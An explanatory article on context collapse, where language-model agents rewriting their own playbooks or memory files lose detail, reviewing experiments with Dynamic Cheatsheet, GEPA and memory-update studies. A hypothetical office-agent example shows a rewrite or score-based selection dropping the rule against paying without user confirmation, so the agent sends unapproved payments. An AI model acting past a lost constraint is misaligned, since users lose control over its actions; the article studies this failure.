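# Context collapse when language-model agents rewrite their own instructions

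## How agents come to rewrite their own instructions

Context collapse occurs when a language model rewrites an accumulated document as a much shorter one and loses much of its content. These documents hold instructions, lessons and rules for AI agents, and in many systems a language model updates them after each task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) coined the term in *Agentic Context Engineering* after a single rewrite cut one such document from 18,282 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 122. An update can also blur a rule or drop one entry among dozens while leaving the document near its full length, and the agent then uses the faulty version in every later task.

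### What an agent reads

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model receives a task, calls a tool (a calendar, a search engine, a command line), reads the result and picks the next call, repeating this until it stops. Its only sources of information are its weights, the numbers fixed by training, and its context, the text sent with each request.

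Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens it can read per request. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* explains that the opening instructions, the tool definitions and the whole message history, including every tool call and its result, count against that limit. Even below that limit, models recall details less accurately as the context grows, according to Anthropic, which says developers should treat context as a finite resource.

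Most agents begin each task with an empty history. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, describes the usual cycle, in which an agent takes a task, reasons, calls tools, delivers an answer and then resets, losing whatever it learned.

Standing instructions are any text that an agent reads at the start of every task, so they persist when its context is reset between tasks. They may be a system prompt (the developer's opening instructions to the model), a file of project conventions, or a playbook, which is a growing document of strategies, warnings and rules that the agent learns from its own work. A mistake in one task can change how the agent handles later tasks only if somebody retrains the model or this text changes.

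### Changing the text and leaving the weights alone

Retraining is the older approach. It takes many examples and a lot of computing, and it is often unavailable to customers who rent a commercial model over the internet without access to its weights. Changing a text file takes much less data and computing. Zhang and colleagues also point out that people can read the file, that new knowledge takes effect while the system is running, and that several models can share the same text.

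The gains can be large. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) let GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, keep a memory of strategies and code while it worked through 100 rounds of the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers into an expression equal to 24. GPT-4o solved 10% of the puzzles with a plain prompt and 99% with the memory. The memory helped because early in the run GPT-4o wrote a short Python program that tries every combination, saved it and reused it from then on. A control run with fuller instructions and an empty memory reached only 19%, so better prompting explains little of the gain.

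Other models gained less from the same set-up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic by hand, and its score rose from 12% to 14%, although on a 2024 mathematics exam the memory raised its score from 23% to 50%. The smaller GPT-4o-mini gained little because it found too few correct solutions and filled its memory with flawed ones. All these models are much weaker than the best models of December 2026, but the method depends on what the model saves, however strong the model is.

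### From reflections to an update loop

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the form of written self-reflection that later systems adopted. One model attempts a task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. A reflection model then reads the record of the attempt and the score, and writes a short note on what went wrong and what to try instead. The agent stores the note in its memory and tries the task again.

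Shinn and colleagues tested the idea on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as finding a spatula in a drawer. An agent running on GPT-3 that wrote reflections completed 130 of 134 tasks and kept solving new ones over 12 rounds of retries, while the same agent without reflections stopped improving after six or seven. On questions about Wikipedia articles, the agent scored 8 percentage points higher when it was shown a written reflection along with its most recent attempt than when it was shown only the attempt. Shinn and colleagues acknowledged that the method depends on the model's ability to judge its own work and has no formal guarantee of success.

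Their memory held only one to three reflections, to stay within the context limits of the time. The design is still in use. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an agent that keeps only its three most recent reflections.

Playbook systems let the notes accumulate and carry them from one task to the next. Their common structure fits on one line:

D(t+1) = U(D(t), e(t))

Here D(t) is the document that the agent reads before task t, e(t) is the newest experience (what the agent saw and did on that task, and the outcome), and U is the update that combines D(t) and e(t) into the next version of the document. The solver is the model that does the task with D(t) in its context, and the editor is the model that carries out U. Often one model fills both roles, with a different prompt for each.

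Suzgun and colleagues write their basic version this way, as M(i+1) = Cur(M(i), x(i), y(i)). M is the memory, x the problem, y the model's own answer, and Cur the "curator", their word for the editor. The experience includes no answer key, so the curator has to judge whether the answer was right before saving anything from it.

Earlier experiences do not appear on the right-hand side of the formula, so they can affect D(t+1) only through what D(t) retains of them. A lesson lost in one update therefore stays lost unless the agent relearns it or the system has kept the raw episode, the unsummarized record of that task. Small risks of loss also compound. If each update preserves a given entry with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the entry has about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred updates (0.99^100).

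The risk at each step depends on the form of U. In whole-document rewriting, the editor reads D(t) and e(t) and writes the full text of D(t+1) to replace the old version. Every sentence passes through the model, including those that nobody meant to change. To edit an entry in place, the editor only issues a command to replace or delete a passage, and ordinary code carries it out and copies everything else exactly. To append, the editor writes one new entry and code adds it to the end. Editing in place and appending are both incremental updates, because the model never outputs the rest of the document.

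Developers can give an agent separate tools for inserting text, replacing an exact passage, and rewriting a whole block. Letta, a company that builds agents with lasting memory, lists one of each in its *Base tools* documentation. It recommends the rewriting tool, memory_rethink, for condensing clutter or for a major reorganization, and advises against using it to add a line.

Anthropic's *Memory tool* has matching commands. If Claude tries to create a file that already exists, Anthropic's reference behaviour is to return an error, but a developer may let the new file overwrite the old one. The developer's code therefore determines whether Claude can replace a whole memory file in one step.

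### One playbook, three updates

Take an office agent that pays invoices, books rooms and answers routine mail. Its playbook has 20 entries. Nineteen are task tips, and one is a constraint, meaning a rule about what the agent must not do, or must do first, whatever the task. Four of the entries read:

- Entry 3: Supplier invoices arrive in the accounts inbox, not in the user's own.
- Entry 7: Put the supplier's name and the invoice number in the payment reference.
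- Entry 12: Book third-floor rooms through reception; the calendar does not show them.
- Entry 20: Never send a payment without the user's confirmation.

On its next task the agent pays an invoice, with the user's confirmation, and the bank's form cuts the reference off after 18 characters. The supplier cannot match the payment and complains. That is e(t), and the lesson is to enter only the invoice number in the reference field.

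If the editor appends, the playbook gains entry 21: "The bank cuts references off after 18 characters, so enter only the invoice number." The 20 old entries stay intact, including the constraint. Entry 7 now contradicts entry 21, and the solver has to work out which to follow. If the developer caps the playbook at 20 entries and discards the oldest first, as in the smart-home agent, adding entry 21 removes entry 1. The constraint is lost after 20 additions, even though no model has judged it useless.

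If the editor works in place, entry 7 becomes "Put only the invoice number in the payment reference; the bank cuts it off after 18 characters." The playbook still has 20 entries and no contradiction, and code has copied the other 19 exactly. The editor could still damage the constraint in entry 20, but only with a command that targets that entry.

If the editor rewrites the whole document, the outcome depends on how faithfully it reproduces the 19 entries that have nothing to do with the lesson. It may copy them word for word and correct entry 7, which gives the same result as an edit in place. It may instead merge everything about money into one line: "Handle payments carefully, keep references short and check details with the user." The new playbook is shorter and reads well, but it has lost the constraint, because an agent could check details with the user and still send a payment the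 user never approved. In a full collapse, all 20 entries might shrink to a paragraph of advice on being accurate and organized.

If the agent loses entry 12, it fails to book a room and has a chance to relearn the tip from that failure. But if it loses entry 20, a payment may go through smoothly, so the next e(t) looks like a success and the editor has no reason to restore the rule.

### Playbooks, memory files and repository files

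The documents in use today go by several names. Zhang and colleagues call them playbooks, and the memory that GPT-4o built up on the Game of 24 was an early example. Memory files are notes that an agent keeps for itself between sessions. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, people write instructions in CLAUDE.md, while Claude records corrections, preferences and ongoing work separately in what Anthropic calls auto memory, which has an index file named MEMORY.md.

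Each session loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of that index, whichever limit comes first. When the file nears a limit, Claude Code reminds Claude to shorten it by moving detail into other files and merging or dropping stale entries. If the file exceeds the limit, Claude Code returns an error with an instruction to rewrite the index, because the next session would not load the excess. An agent that normally makes small edits is therefore told to rewrite the index once the file passes a predictable size.

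Repository instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md, are stored with a project's code and give coding agents its build commands, conventions and warnings. Agents from different companies share the AGENTS.md format, which more than 60,000 open-source projects use. OpenAI's main repository has had 88 AGENTS.md files, each for a different subproject. OpenAI (2025) contributed the format to the Agentic AI Foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation.

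Kearns (2026) stresses in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* that the format is ordinary Markdown, with no mandatory sections or fixed schema. The format therefore doesn't require a constraint to be marked differently from a tip about quotation marks. People write many of these files by hand, but most coding agents can draft one. Claude Code can also propose cuts to an existing CLAUDE.md, in which case a person approves the result of the update loop.

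### Neighbouring terms

In social media research, "context collapse" has an older, unrelated meaning. Scholars such as Marwick and boyd, in *I Tweet Honestly, I Tweet Passionately*, use it for the way a platform merges many separate audiences into one.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes how models degrade when their training data comes from earlier models. Unlike this model collapse, which damages the weights, context collapse leaves them unchanged, and anyone who kept a copy of the old instructions can undo it.

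Compaction is more closely related to context collapse. It replaces a long working history with a summary so that the agent can continue within its context window. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes an automatic version that summarizes older context as a conversation approaches the limit. OpenAI also has one, which outputs an item that people cannot read. Compaction deliberately shortens the history of a task in progress, whereas context collapse happens by accident to a document meant to serve every task.

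In Claude Code, the two operations act on different text. After compaction, the program rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk and puts it back into the session. An instruction that the user gave only in conversation is not on disk, so it lasts only if the summary includes it.

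## Why rewritten documents become short

Rewriting the whole document at each update exposes every entry to error, but that doesn't explain why the document gets shorter. Zhang and colleagues describe two ways in which detail goes missing. Context collapse can happen in a single update. Brevity bias is slower and affects methods that search for a good prompt by trial and error. These methods settle on short, general instructions and may never write the details down.

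### How Dynamic Cheatsheet updates its memory

Suzgun and colleagues built two versions of Dynamic Cheatsheet, the system GPT-4o was using when it learned to solve the Game of 24 with a program. The collapse that Zhang and colleagues reported happened in the cumulative version, which rewrites the whole document after every problem. The model answers the problem using the current cheatsheet, and then the same model, given the curator's prompt, judges the answer and writes a complete new cheatsheet.

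When the curator rewrites the memory, it should store answers that look correct and would help with other problems, and correct or remove entries that were wrong or have been superseded by a better method. It should also keep the whole memory clear and compact, so the design includes some pressure to shorten it.

Suzgun and colleagues had a reason for this. When they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the full record of its earlier problems and answers, it solved only 26.7% of the problems on the 2024 mathematics exam, little more than half its score with the cumulative cheatsheet.

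The cumulative version keeps no record of past problems outside the cheatsheet, so the old cheatsheet is the only copy of its lessons. The other version looks up the three most similar earlier problems before each new one and gives them to the curator along with the cheatsheet, so the curator can restore a lesson that has dropped out.

Even a small update requires a lot of copying. If the cheatsheet has 18,000 tokens and the new lesson has 50, more than 99% of what the curator should write is existing text, and any tendency to abbreviate affects all of it.

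### The AppWorld collapse

AppWorld is a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps, such as email and a file system. Zhang and colleagues ran the cumulative Dynamic Cheatsheet on it with DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model from 2025. The agent's accuracy was 66.7% at step 60 and fell to 57.1% when the next rewrite cut the cheatsheet from 18,282 tokens to 122. The same agent scored 63.7% without a cheatsheet.

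The accuracy figures, 66.7 and 57.1, are probably scores for two versions of the cheatsheet on the same set of tasks. They can't be running averages, because one failed task can lower an average over 60 tasks by only about a point. If they are scores for two versions, the agent scored three points above the baseline with the 18,282-token version, and its score fell by nearly ten points when those tokens were lost.

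The agent ended up below the baseline, which is odd because an agent with a nearly empty cheatsheet should do about as well as one with none. The remaining 122 tokens may have contained bad advice. The surrounding prompt may also have hurt performance, because Dynamic Cheatsheet tells the solver to search the cheatsheet for patterns, plan, explain its reasoning and check its work, and the baseline agent gets none of these instructions.

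Suzgun and colleagues had tested such instructions with an empty cheatsheet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 61.2% to 57.2% on engineering questions but rose from 23.3% to 36.7% on the 2024 mathematics exam. The 6.6-point gap to the baseline is therefore hard to interpret. The drop from 66.7% to 57.1% is better evidence of harm, because the surrounding prompt was presumably the same before and after.

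Dynamic Cheatsheet did better over whole runs than this episode suggests. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' average scores, in percent, for AppWorld and for two financial analysis tests on which the curator could not see the correct answers. GPT-5.1's AppWorld figures cover only the easier of the benchmark's two test sets.

| Model | AppWorld, no adaptation | AppWorld, Dynamic Cheatsheet | Finance, no adaptation | Finance, Dynamic Cheatsheet |
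|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42.4 | 51.9 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 34.6 | 33.1 | 69.1 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.2 | 58.9 | 73.3 | 69.5 |

Dynamic Cheatsheet raised the AppWorld average by 9.5 points with DeepSeek-V3.1, the model in the collapse case. The 63.7% baseline in that case matches the plain agent's completion rate on the easier test set, where Dynamic Cheatsheet completed 65.5% of tasks over the full run. If the collapse happened during that run, the agent's results on other tasks made up for the loss.

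The finance losses probably come more from wrong lessons than from short documents. When Zhang and colleagues gave the curator the correct answers, the same method and model scored 71.8% on finance, 2.7 points above the baseline.

Zhang and colleagues consider collapse a fundamental risk of having a language model rewrite its whole context, rather than a fault specific to Dynamic Cheatsheet. When they made their own system rewrite its full playbook at each step, it averaged 56.9% on the easier AppWorld set, compared with 53.3% with no adaptation and 70.3% with incremental updates. Full rewriting therefore lost most of the gain from incremental updates, but the agent still did better than it did without a playbook.

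The researchers don't report how often collapses occur. If one rewrite in 1,000 collapsed, about 6% of runs would show a collapse within 60 updates, compared with about 45% if one in 100 did. A single run that collapsed is compatible with either rate, especially when the researchers selected it because of the collapse.

Suzgun and colleagues noticed a related failure before Zhang and colleagues coined the term "context collapse". The curator sometimes wrote a remark such as "Previous content [...] preserved" instead of the content itself. The new cheatsheet then contained the remark but not the old text, so the next solver could not use that text. Suzgun and colleagues warned that such updates could lower the quality of the memory over time, but they gave no count of them.

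Other cheatsheets survived repeated rewriting. Suzgun and colleagues measured the overlap in wording between successive drafts of GPT-4o's Game of 24 cheatsheet. After the first few puzzles, the drafts stayed very similar, though the overlap fluctuated slightly more in the cumulative version during the second half of the run. This cheatsheet was easy to preserve because its most valuable content was one short program.

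*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reproduces a Dynamic Cheatsheet memory from a shopping task. The memory still contained specific sizes, colour names and price thresholds, along with examples of near-matches to reject.

*RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a newer system, gives the model similar freedom to remove things. After each practice task that a second model had checked, an agent running on GLM-5.3 could add, revise or delete material in its memory. With the resulting memory, its score on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test that gives partial credit, rose from 71.97% to 78.98%. This shows that a model can prune its own notes and still benefit from them, but it doesn't test whole-document rewriting, because the agent could revise its memory without reproducing all of it.

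Large but less extreme cuts also happen outside these experiments. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) reports that a mass rewrite of a repository's instruction file typically reduced the number of instructions by 73.1%.

### GEPA's loop and its case for short prompts

Context collapse can happen only to a document that is already long, but brevity bias can affect a method that starts with one sentence. Zhang and colleagues' first example of brevity bias is GEPA, an optimizer whose developers count short prompts among its strengths.

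Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, set out a loop of reflection, rewriting and selection. The name stands for "Genetic-Pareto". A developer supplies a system with a simple starting prompt, a set of tasks and a way to score the answers. GEPA reserves some of the tasks for ranking prompts and draws its lessons from the rest. It then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a prompt from the pool, which at first holds only the starting prompt.
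2. Run it on three tasks, and record the reasoning, the tool calls, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message.
3. Show the prompt and these records to a reflection model, which diagnoses what went wrong and writes a new prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same three tasks. If the score improves, add it to the pool and score it on the ranking tasks; otherwise discard it.

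When the budget for test runs is spent, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the ranking tasks.

The selection method in step 1 helps preserve unusual prompts. GEPA records which prompts scored highest on each ranking task and drops any prompt that another one dominates. It then picks at random from the rest, with each prompt's probability proportional to the number of tasks on which it scored highest. A prompt that is mediocre on average but best on a few awkward tasks can therefore still be used to produce new prompts. Agrawal and colleagues compared this rule with always developing the current best prompt. Averaged over four benchmarks, GEPA's rule improved the small open-weight model Qwen3 8B by 12.44 points, compared with 6.05 for the simpler rule.

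Unlike Dynamic Cheatsheet, GEPA tests every rewrite before accepting it and keeps the earlier versions, although its reflection model also writes each new prompt in full. A rewrite that cut a good prompt to 122 tokens and lowered its score would probably fail in step 4. If it passed by chance on three tasks, its parent would still be in the pool.

GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than those from MIPROv2, an optimizer that searches for instructions and worked examples together. Agrawal and colleagues report the typical difference inconsistently, once as about 33% shorter and once as less than 33% of the length.

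Short prompts are cheaper, because providers charge for every input token, and models respond to them sooner. GEPA's prompts also worked better. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, averaged 65.2% over six benchmarks with GEPA's prompts, 58.7% with MIPROv2's and 53.0% with the starting prompts.

But the comparison is mainly between instructions and examples. Worked examples make up most of the tokens in MIPROv2's prompts, while instructions make up most of the tokens in GEPA's. The result supports replacing long examples with rules, but it has little bearing on whether an agent does better with ten rules or fifty.

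GEPA makes prompts longer than the ones it starts with. For one step of a system that answers questions from Wikipedia, the starting prompt was a single line naming the input and output fields. GEPA expanded it into several sections of guidance, including very specific advice. For example, if a summary gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the next search should target the region.

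Another benchmark, PUPA, tests whether a model can reword a user's request so that an outside model can help without learning anything private. The starting prompt had two sentences and scored 82.3. After a few revisions, it was pages long and scored 94.7.

On PUPA, the prompt's privacy constraints became stricter over the revisions. One version requires names to be completely removed or replaced and forbids lightly obscuring them. Stricter constraints helped a prompt outscore others because leaked personal details lower the PUPA score, and the feedback reports leaks separately from answer quality.

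Other groups have seen GEPA's prompts grow. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), the final prompts were about twice as long as the initial ones and had gained specialist advice, such as when to use Eisenstein's criterion, a test for whether a polynomial can be factored. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) restricted the reflection model, GPT-5.2, to small edits. The prompts kept their original opening and output format and grew into what the paper calls a "checklist of don'ts".

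So GEPA is a poor example of a method that makes prompts short. Zhang and colleagues may still be right that its prompts contain too little for some agents. On AppWorld, GEPA raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4% to 46.4%, while their own long playbooks raised it to 59.4%. However, the two systems differ in many ways besides length.

### Near-identical prompts from OPRO

Zhang and colleagues' other example is *The Prompt Alchemist* by Gao, Wang and colleagues (2025), who wanted better prompts for writing unit tests, the small programs that check whether a piece of software works. They first tried existing optimizers on Defects4J, a collection of bugs from real Java projects. One optimizer was OPRO, which shows a model the earlier prompts and asks it for a new one that scores higher.

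OPRO prompted the model each time for an instruction different from all the previous ones. Four of the generated prompts still begin "Create unit tests to", followed by a request to verify correctness, validate functionality, or ensure or confirm that methods behave as expected.

None of the four mentions anything that makes Java tests fail. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, the tests written with the starting prompt and the optimized prompt both lacked code for handling exceptions and crashed in the same way.

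Rewording such a prompt doesn't help much either. ChatGPT's tests covered between 21.9% and 24.5% of the program's lines across three hand-written versions, and the version that worked best for ChatGPT worked worst for Llama 3.1. OPRO was choosing among paraphrases whose small differences in performance depended on the model.

Gao and colleagues diagnose the problem as low diversity, meaning that the optimizer explores a small region of possible prompts and gets stuck at a local optimum, where no nearby wording scores better. They don't describe any shortening. The plain prompts they print are one sentence long to begin with, so OPRO had little detail to remove, and it failed by adding none. Zhang and colleagues cite this as optimization collapsing towards short prompts, which is more than the example shows.

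The difference from GEPA probably comes from the model's input. A model can write a rule about a compiler error if it is given the error message, but not if it is given only earlier prompts. Gao and colleagues' own method, MAPS, turns recurring failures into rules, and its tests achieved 6.19% higher line coverage on average than those from four other optimizers. Part of that gain may come from the extra information about the surrounding code that MAPS adds to the prompt.

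### When a short document is enough

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks need few instructions. They say one reusable rule may be all an agent needs for the Game of 24. For HotPotQA, the Wikipedia question set, they think concise advice on finding and combining evidence often works better than a long context.

The Game of 24 is a clear case of a task that needs only a short document. Once GPT-4o had saved its search program, nothing else in the cheatsheet could add much. HotPotQA is a less clear case, because GEPA wrote guidance about parishes and regions for it. GPT-4.1 mini's score on HotPotQA rose from 38% to 69% with GEPA's prompts, which are concise only in comparison with a playbook of 18,000 tokens.

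*TextReg* (2026) offers a formal argument for brevity. It treats a prompt p as a set of directives and gives each directive r a scope s(r) between 0 and 1, which is high if r is useful across the range of inputs the prompt may meet and low if it fits only a few. The inefficiency of the prompt is then a product:

I(p) = C(p) × W(p)

C(p) is the space the prompt takes up in the context, and W(p) is how much its directives fail to give broadly applicable guidance. A long prompt can be efficient by this measure if its directives are widely useful. If they are mostly narrow, the prompt is inefficient and may also be overfitted, with rules that suit the particular mistakes seen in training and little else.

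Trimming by scope works better for task tips than for constraints, because scope measures how often a rule is useful and leaves out how much damage breaking it would do. In the office agent's playbook, "Never send a payment without the user's confirmation" applies only when there is something to pay. If the agent spends most of its time booking rooms, the rule has low scope, and the editor would cut it early.

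Length alone is a poor guide to a prompt's quality. *Textual User Taste* (2026) compares seven hand-written prompts that tell language models how to write user profiles for a recommender system. The longest prompt produced the most factual and coherent profiles, while a shorter one produced the most specific. An automatic optimizer then reached 80.2% on a combined measure with a prompt of about 2,000 tokens, a third the length of the best hand-written one. The paper also describes a separate attempt to shorten prompts with a tool that deletes low-information words but leaves the safety instructions unchanged.

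### Tested and untested explanations

Suzgun and colleagues suggest that the placeholder remarks appear because most large models process long inputs well but struggle to produce equally long and well-organized outputs. They did no experiment to test this explanation.

Output habits can't fully explain the AppWorld case. The cumulative version writes out the full cheatsheet at every update, and DeepSeek-V3.1 was evidently able to write a long one, since it produced 18,282 tokens one step before it produced 122. Something made it switch from copying to summarizing, and Zhang and colleagues did not investigate what. Output habits remain a plausible conjecture until they are tested directly. One test would be to give the same model documents of several lengths, each with one small correction to make, and count the entries that remain.

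There is somewhat more evidence that the wording of the update prompt affects length. Suzgun and colleagues tell their curator to keep the memory compact. Agrawal and colleagues tell GEPA's reflection model to identify "all niche and domain specific factual information" and include it, because the assistant may not have it later. A cheatsheet collapsed under the first instruction, while GEPA's prompts grew under the second. This is consistent with models following instructions about length, but the two systems also differ in their tasks, models, feedback and selection.

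*ESPO* (2026), which treats GEPA's prompts as bloated, provides a closer test. It compares standard GEPA with a variant that is told to write compactly and limited to 1.2 times the starting prompt's length. The variant's final prompt had 1,171 characters, compared with 1,878 for standard GEPA, but accuracy did not improve. The paper attributes this to GEPA's lack of a structured diagnosis of errors, without which it could not tell essential rules from redundant ones and discarded both. ESPO's own method, which sorts the errors first, reached 74.67% accuracy with a prompt of 1,004 characters.

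The variant was run only once, and the instruction and the limit changed together, so their effects can't be separated. The test does show that a firm demand for brevity shortens a prompt. It is still unknown how much a milder request for compactness contributed to the AppWorld collapse.

Selection by score cannot have caused that collapse, because Dynamic Cheatsheet replaces the old cheatsheet with the newest one however badly the new one performs. GEPA does select by score, but its score doesn't reward short prompts. Agrawal and colleagues observed that the optimizers with higher scores tended to write shorter prompts. The long prompts in that comparison consisted mostly of worked examples, so the pattern is not evidence that selection favours brevity. Their experiment on selection rules compared scores and did not address length.

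Selection could still remove particular rules without favouring short prompts in general. Suppose the payment rule matters in 2% of an office agent's tasks. GEPA's first check uses three tasks drawn at random, which would include a payment task only about 6% of the time, so a rewrite that drops the rule and improves something else will usually pass. About six of the 300 tasks used for ranking would involve a payment. Even if the agent failed all six, the rewrite would rank higher than the old prompt if it succeeded on seven other tasks that the old prompt failed.

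That calculation also assumes that the score counts an unapproved payment as a failure, as PUPA's score counts a leak. Otherwise, dropping the rule would not lower the score.

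## How repeated updates distort what is kept

A document can also lose detail gradually. One update drops a condition, another makes a number less precise, and the losses accumulate because each update starts from the previous version.

### The arithmetic of repeated loss

Suppose an editor rewrites a playbook from the current version alone, with no new experience and no access to earlier drafts. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, the rewrite cannot contain more information about the original than the current version does. In symbols, if D(1) is a rewrite of D(0) and D(2) is a rewrite of D(1), then

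I(D(0); D(2)) ≤ I(D(0); D(1))

where I(A; B) measures how much text B reveals about text A. The editor may guess a missing detail from general knowledge, but once the office agent's 18-character limit on payment references is gone, the editor has nothing from which to work it out.

A rewrite can still make the document more useful, for instance by removing a bad tip. The agent can also relearn a lost tip from new experience, such as a failed task.

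Small losses compound with each rewrite, so an editor that rewrites more often loses more detail. If each detail has a 98% chance of surviving a rewrite, independently of the others, 36% remain after 50 rewrites (0.98^50). Over 400 tasks, an editor that rewrites after every task keeps about 0.03% of the original details, while one that rewrites every 40 tasks keeps 82%.

Real losses are not independent. A collapse removes many details at once, and a phrase that has survived ten rewrites may be easy to copy an eleventh time. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, GPT-5-mini saw a single puzzle, whose rule was to recolour the largest object, and rewrote its memory of it 50 times. After the first round, the entry still mentioned "max size". By round 50, it referred only to "a derived per-object numeric attribute", which could be size, height or anything else a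 program can count.

The calculation also omits errors that an editor adds. When GPT-5.4 updated its memory from a mix of successful and failed attempts, two of its five final entries described a rule about shifting the strokes of letter-like shapes. No puzzle in the set used such a rule. The model had derived it from a recurring fragment of faulty code.

In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) prove limits for a related case, the compaction of an agent's working history. In their model, the agent must write a summary of at most B bits before it knows what question it will have to answer. The smallest B that keeps the error below a given level equals the problem's one-way communication complexity, which is the length of the shortest message that lets a second party answer without seeing the original.

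An agent may record which software packages a project uses and later have to say, without error, whether any given package is among them. Any two different lists need different summaries, because the correct answer differs for at least one package. When the possible packages far outnumber those in the project, the summary has to be about as long as the list. Tirmazi and colleagues also gave Anthropic's compaction service 15,000 items and said that later questions would only be about whether a given item was among them. After compaction, the answers were about as accurate as random guesses, and much less accurate than those from a standard data structure of the same size.

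The lower bound holds for any text that must fit a fixed space, so it applies to a playbook with a size cap, but it doesn't explain losses from a document with room to spare. The proofs also cover only one compaction. A later round works on the output of an earlier one and can only discard more of the original history, but Tirmazi and colleagues leave open how fast errors grow with the number of rounds. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, shows users a warning that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate", but the size of this effect has to be measured by experiment.

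### Problems that GPT-5.4 had already solved

*Useful Memories* reports the most detailed experiments, many of which use puzzles modelled on ARC-AGI. The solver sees pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and writes a Python function that applies it. The researchers generated the puzzles from six families of rules for selecting objects, such as "the largest" or "those inside a frame", and seven transformations, such as recolouring or shifting.

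One experiment began with 19 problems that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. GPT-5.4 then acted as an editor and built a memory from those problems and their correct solutions. In the one-pass condition, the editor read the whole set before writing its lessons. In the streamed condition, it updated the memory after each problem and went through the set ten times. When tested again, GPT-5.4 solved 18 of the 19 problems with the one-pass memory and 10 with the streamed memory.

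The paper gives GPT-5.4's failure rate on the problems as 54% in the abstract but 46% in the body. The count of 10 solved problems works out to a failure rate of 47%.

The memory from one such run helps explain the failures. After ten passes over 19 puzzles from all six families, it held a single entry, which described how to take the largest object as a frame, erase it and everything outside it, and hollow out whatever lay inside. GPT-5.4 was then given a new puzzle whose rule was to erase every object of one colour. It passed all ten test grids without the memory, but with the memory it applied the frame method and failed all ten.

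The fall from 100% probably overstates the damage. The researchers chose the 19 problems because GPT-5.4 had solved them, and a model that solves a problem once may fail it the next time. When they repeated the experiment ten times, the one-pass memory averaged 70.0% and the streamed memory 55.8%. The gap persisted but was much smaller. Those ten runs have no score without memory.

A fairer measure comes from a larger set of 33 problems that GPT-5.4 solved without memory in at least half of ten runs. On this set, GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% with no memory, 55.1% after one pass of streamed updates and 38.5% after ten passes, with standard deviations of about five points. After the tenth pass, it failed 13 of the 33 problems in all ten attempts. A model that solves a problem half the time has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing it ten times in a row, so bad luck cannot explain 13 such problems.

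Long prompts don't explain the decline either. Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens with irrelevant puzzles lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by only 3.6 points. Optimizing the solver's instructions with the prompt optimizer GEPA recovered much of the loss, raising accuracy with a damaged memory from 47.9% to 66.3%. The best prompt included instructions to treat any stored strategy as a tentative hint and ignore it if it conflicted with the examples. GPT-5.4 could still solve many of these puzzles, but by default it relied too much on the memory.

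### Decline at full length

The same pattern of early gains and later losses appeared in simulated shopping and housework. On WebShop, where an agent searches an online shop and buys a product that fits a description, the researchers tested Agent Workflow Memory, a method that turns successful sessions into reusable procedures. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.64 with a memory built from 8 sessions and 0.20 with one built from 128, the same score as with no memory.

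A single bad procedure can make an agent perform much worse. One of the eight procedures in a WebShop memory was to keep turning pages until a suitable item appeared, with no definition of "suitable". After researchers deleted only that procedure, GPT-5.4-mini's perfect purchases rose from 7 to 14 out of 50, and its page turns fell from 421 to 181. They ran each version only once, but GPT-5-mini also improved, from 18 to 23 perfect purchases.

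On ALFWorld, the household simulation, the memory stayed long but became less useful. GPT-5.4 first wrote ten lessons from 768 records of successful tasks. GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model, then rewrote the whole memory 200 times, with six new records each time. The solver Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 of 48 tasks with the original lessons, 22 with the final version, and 19 without memory.

The final memory had 38 entries, up from the original ten. But 21 of them began with advice to light the target with the desk lamp, which matters only in the 8 test tasks about examining an object under a light. The memory had also lost the lesson that the agent could cool or clean an object while holding it, without first putting it into the fridge or sink.

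In a similar run with the same editor, a single update replaced 50 memory entries, totaling 48,506 characters, with one entry of 1,960 characters. The score of the solver, Qwen3.5-27B, dropped from 37 to 24 out of 48 tasks, which was still better than with no memory. This is a second documented case of context collapse, besides the one on AppWorld. In the other run, the solver did slightly worse than this after 200 updates of slow erosion, although its memory never looked short.

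A weak editor was not the only cause of decline. In another test, four stronger models could inspect, revise or delete anything in their own memories through OpenCode, a general coding agent. Each model had the largest reasoning budget it allowed. The table shows accuracy, in percent, on 50 ARC-AGI problems.

| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
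| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

*Useful Memories* describes every model as falling to or below its level without memory, which is wrong for Claude Sonnet 5. After 400 steps, it was still eight points above that level. Of the other three models, GLM 5.2 finished at its level without memory, while GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro finished ten points below theirs.

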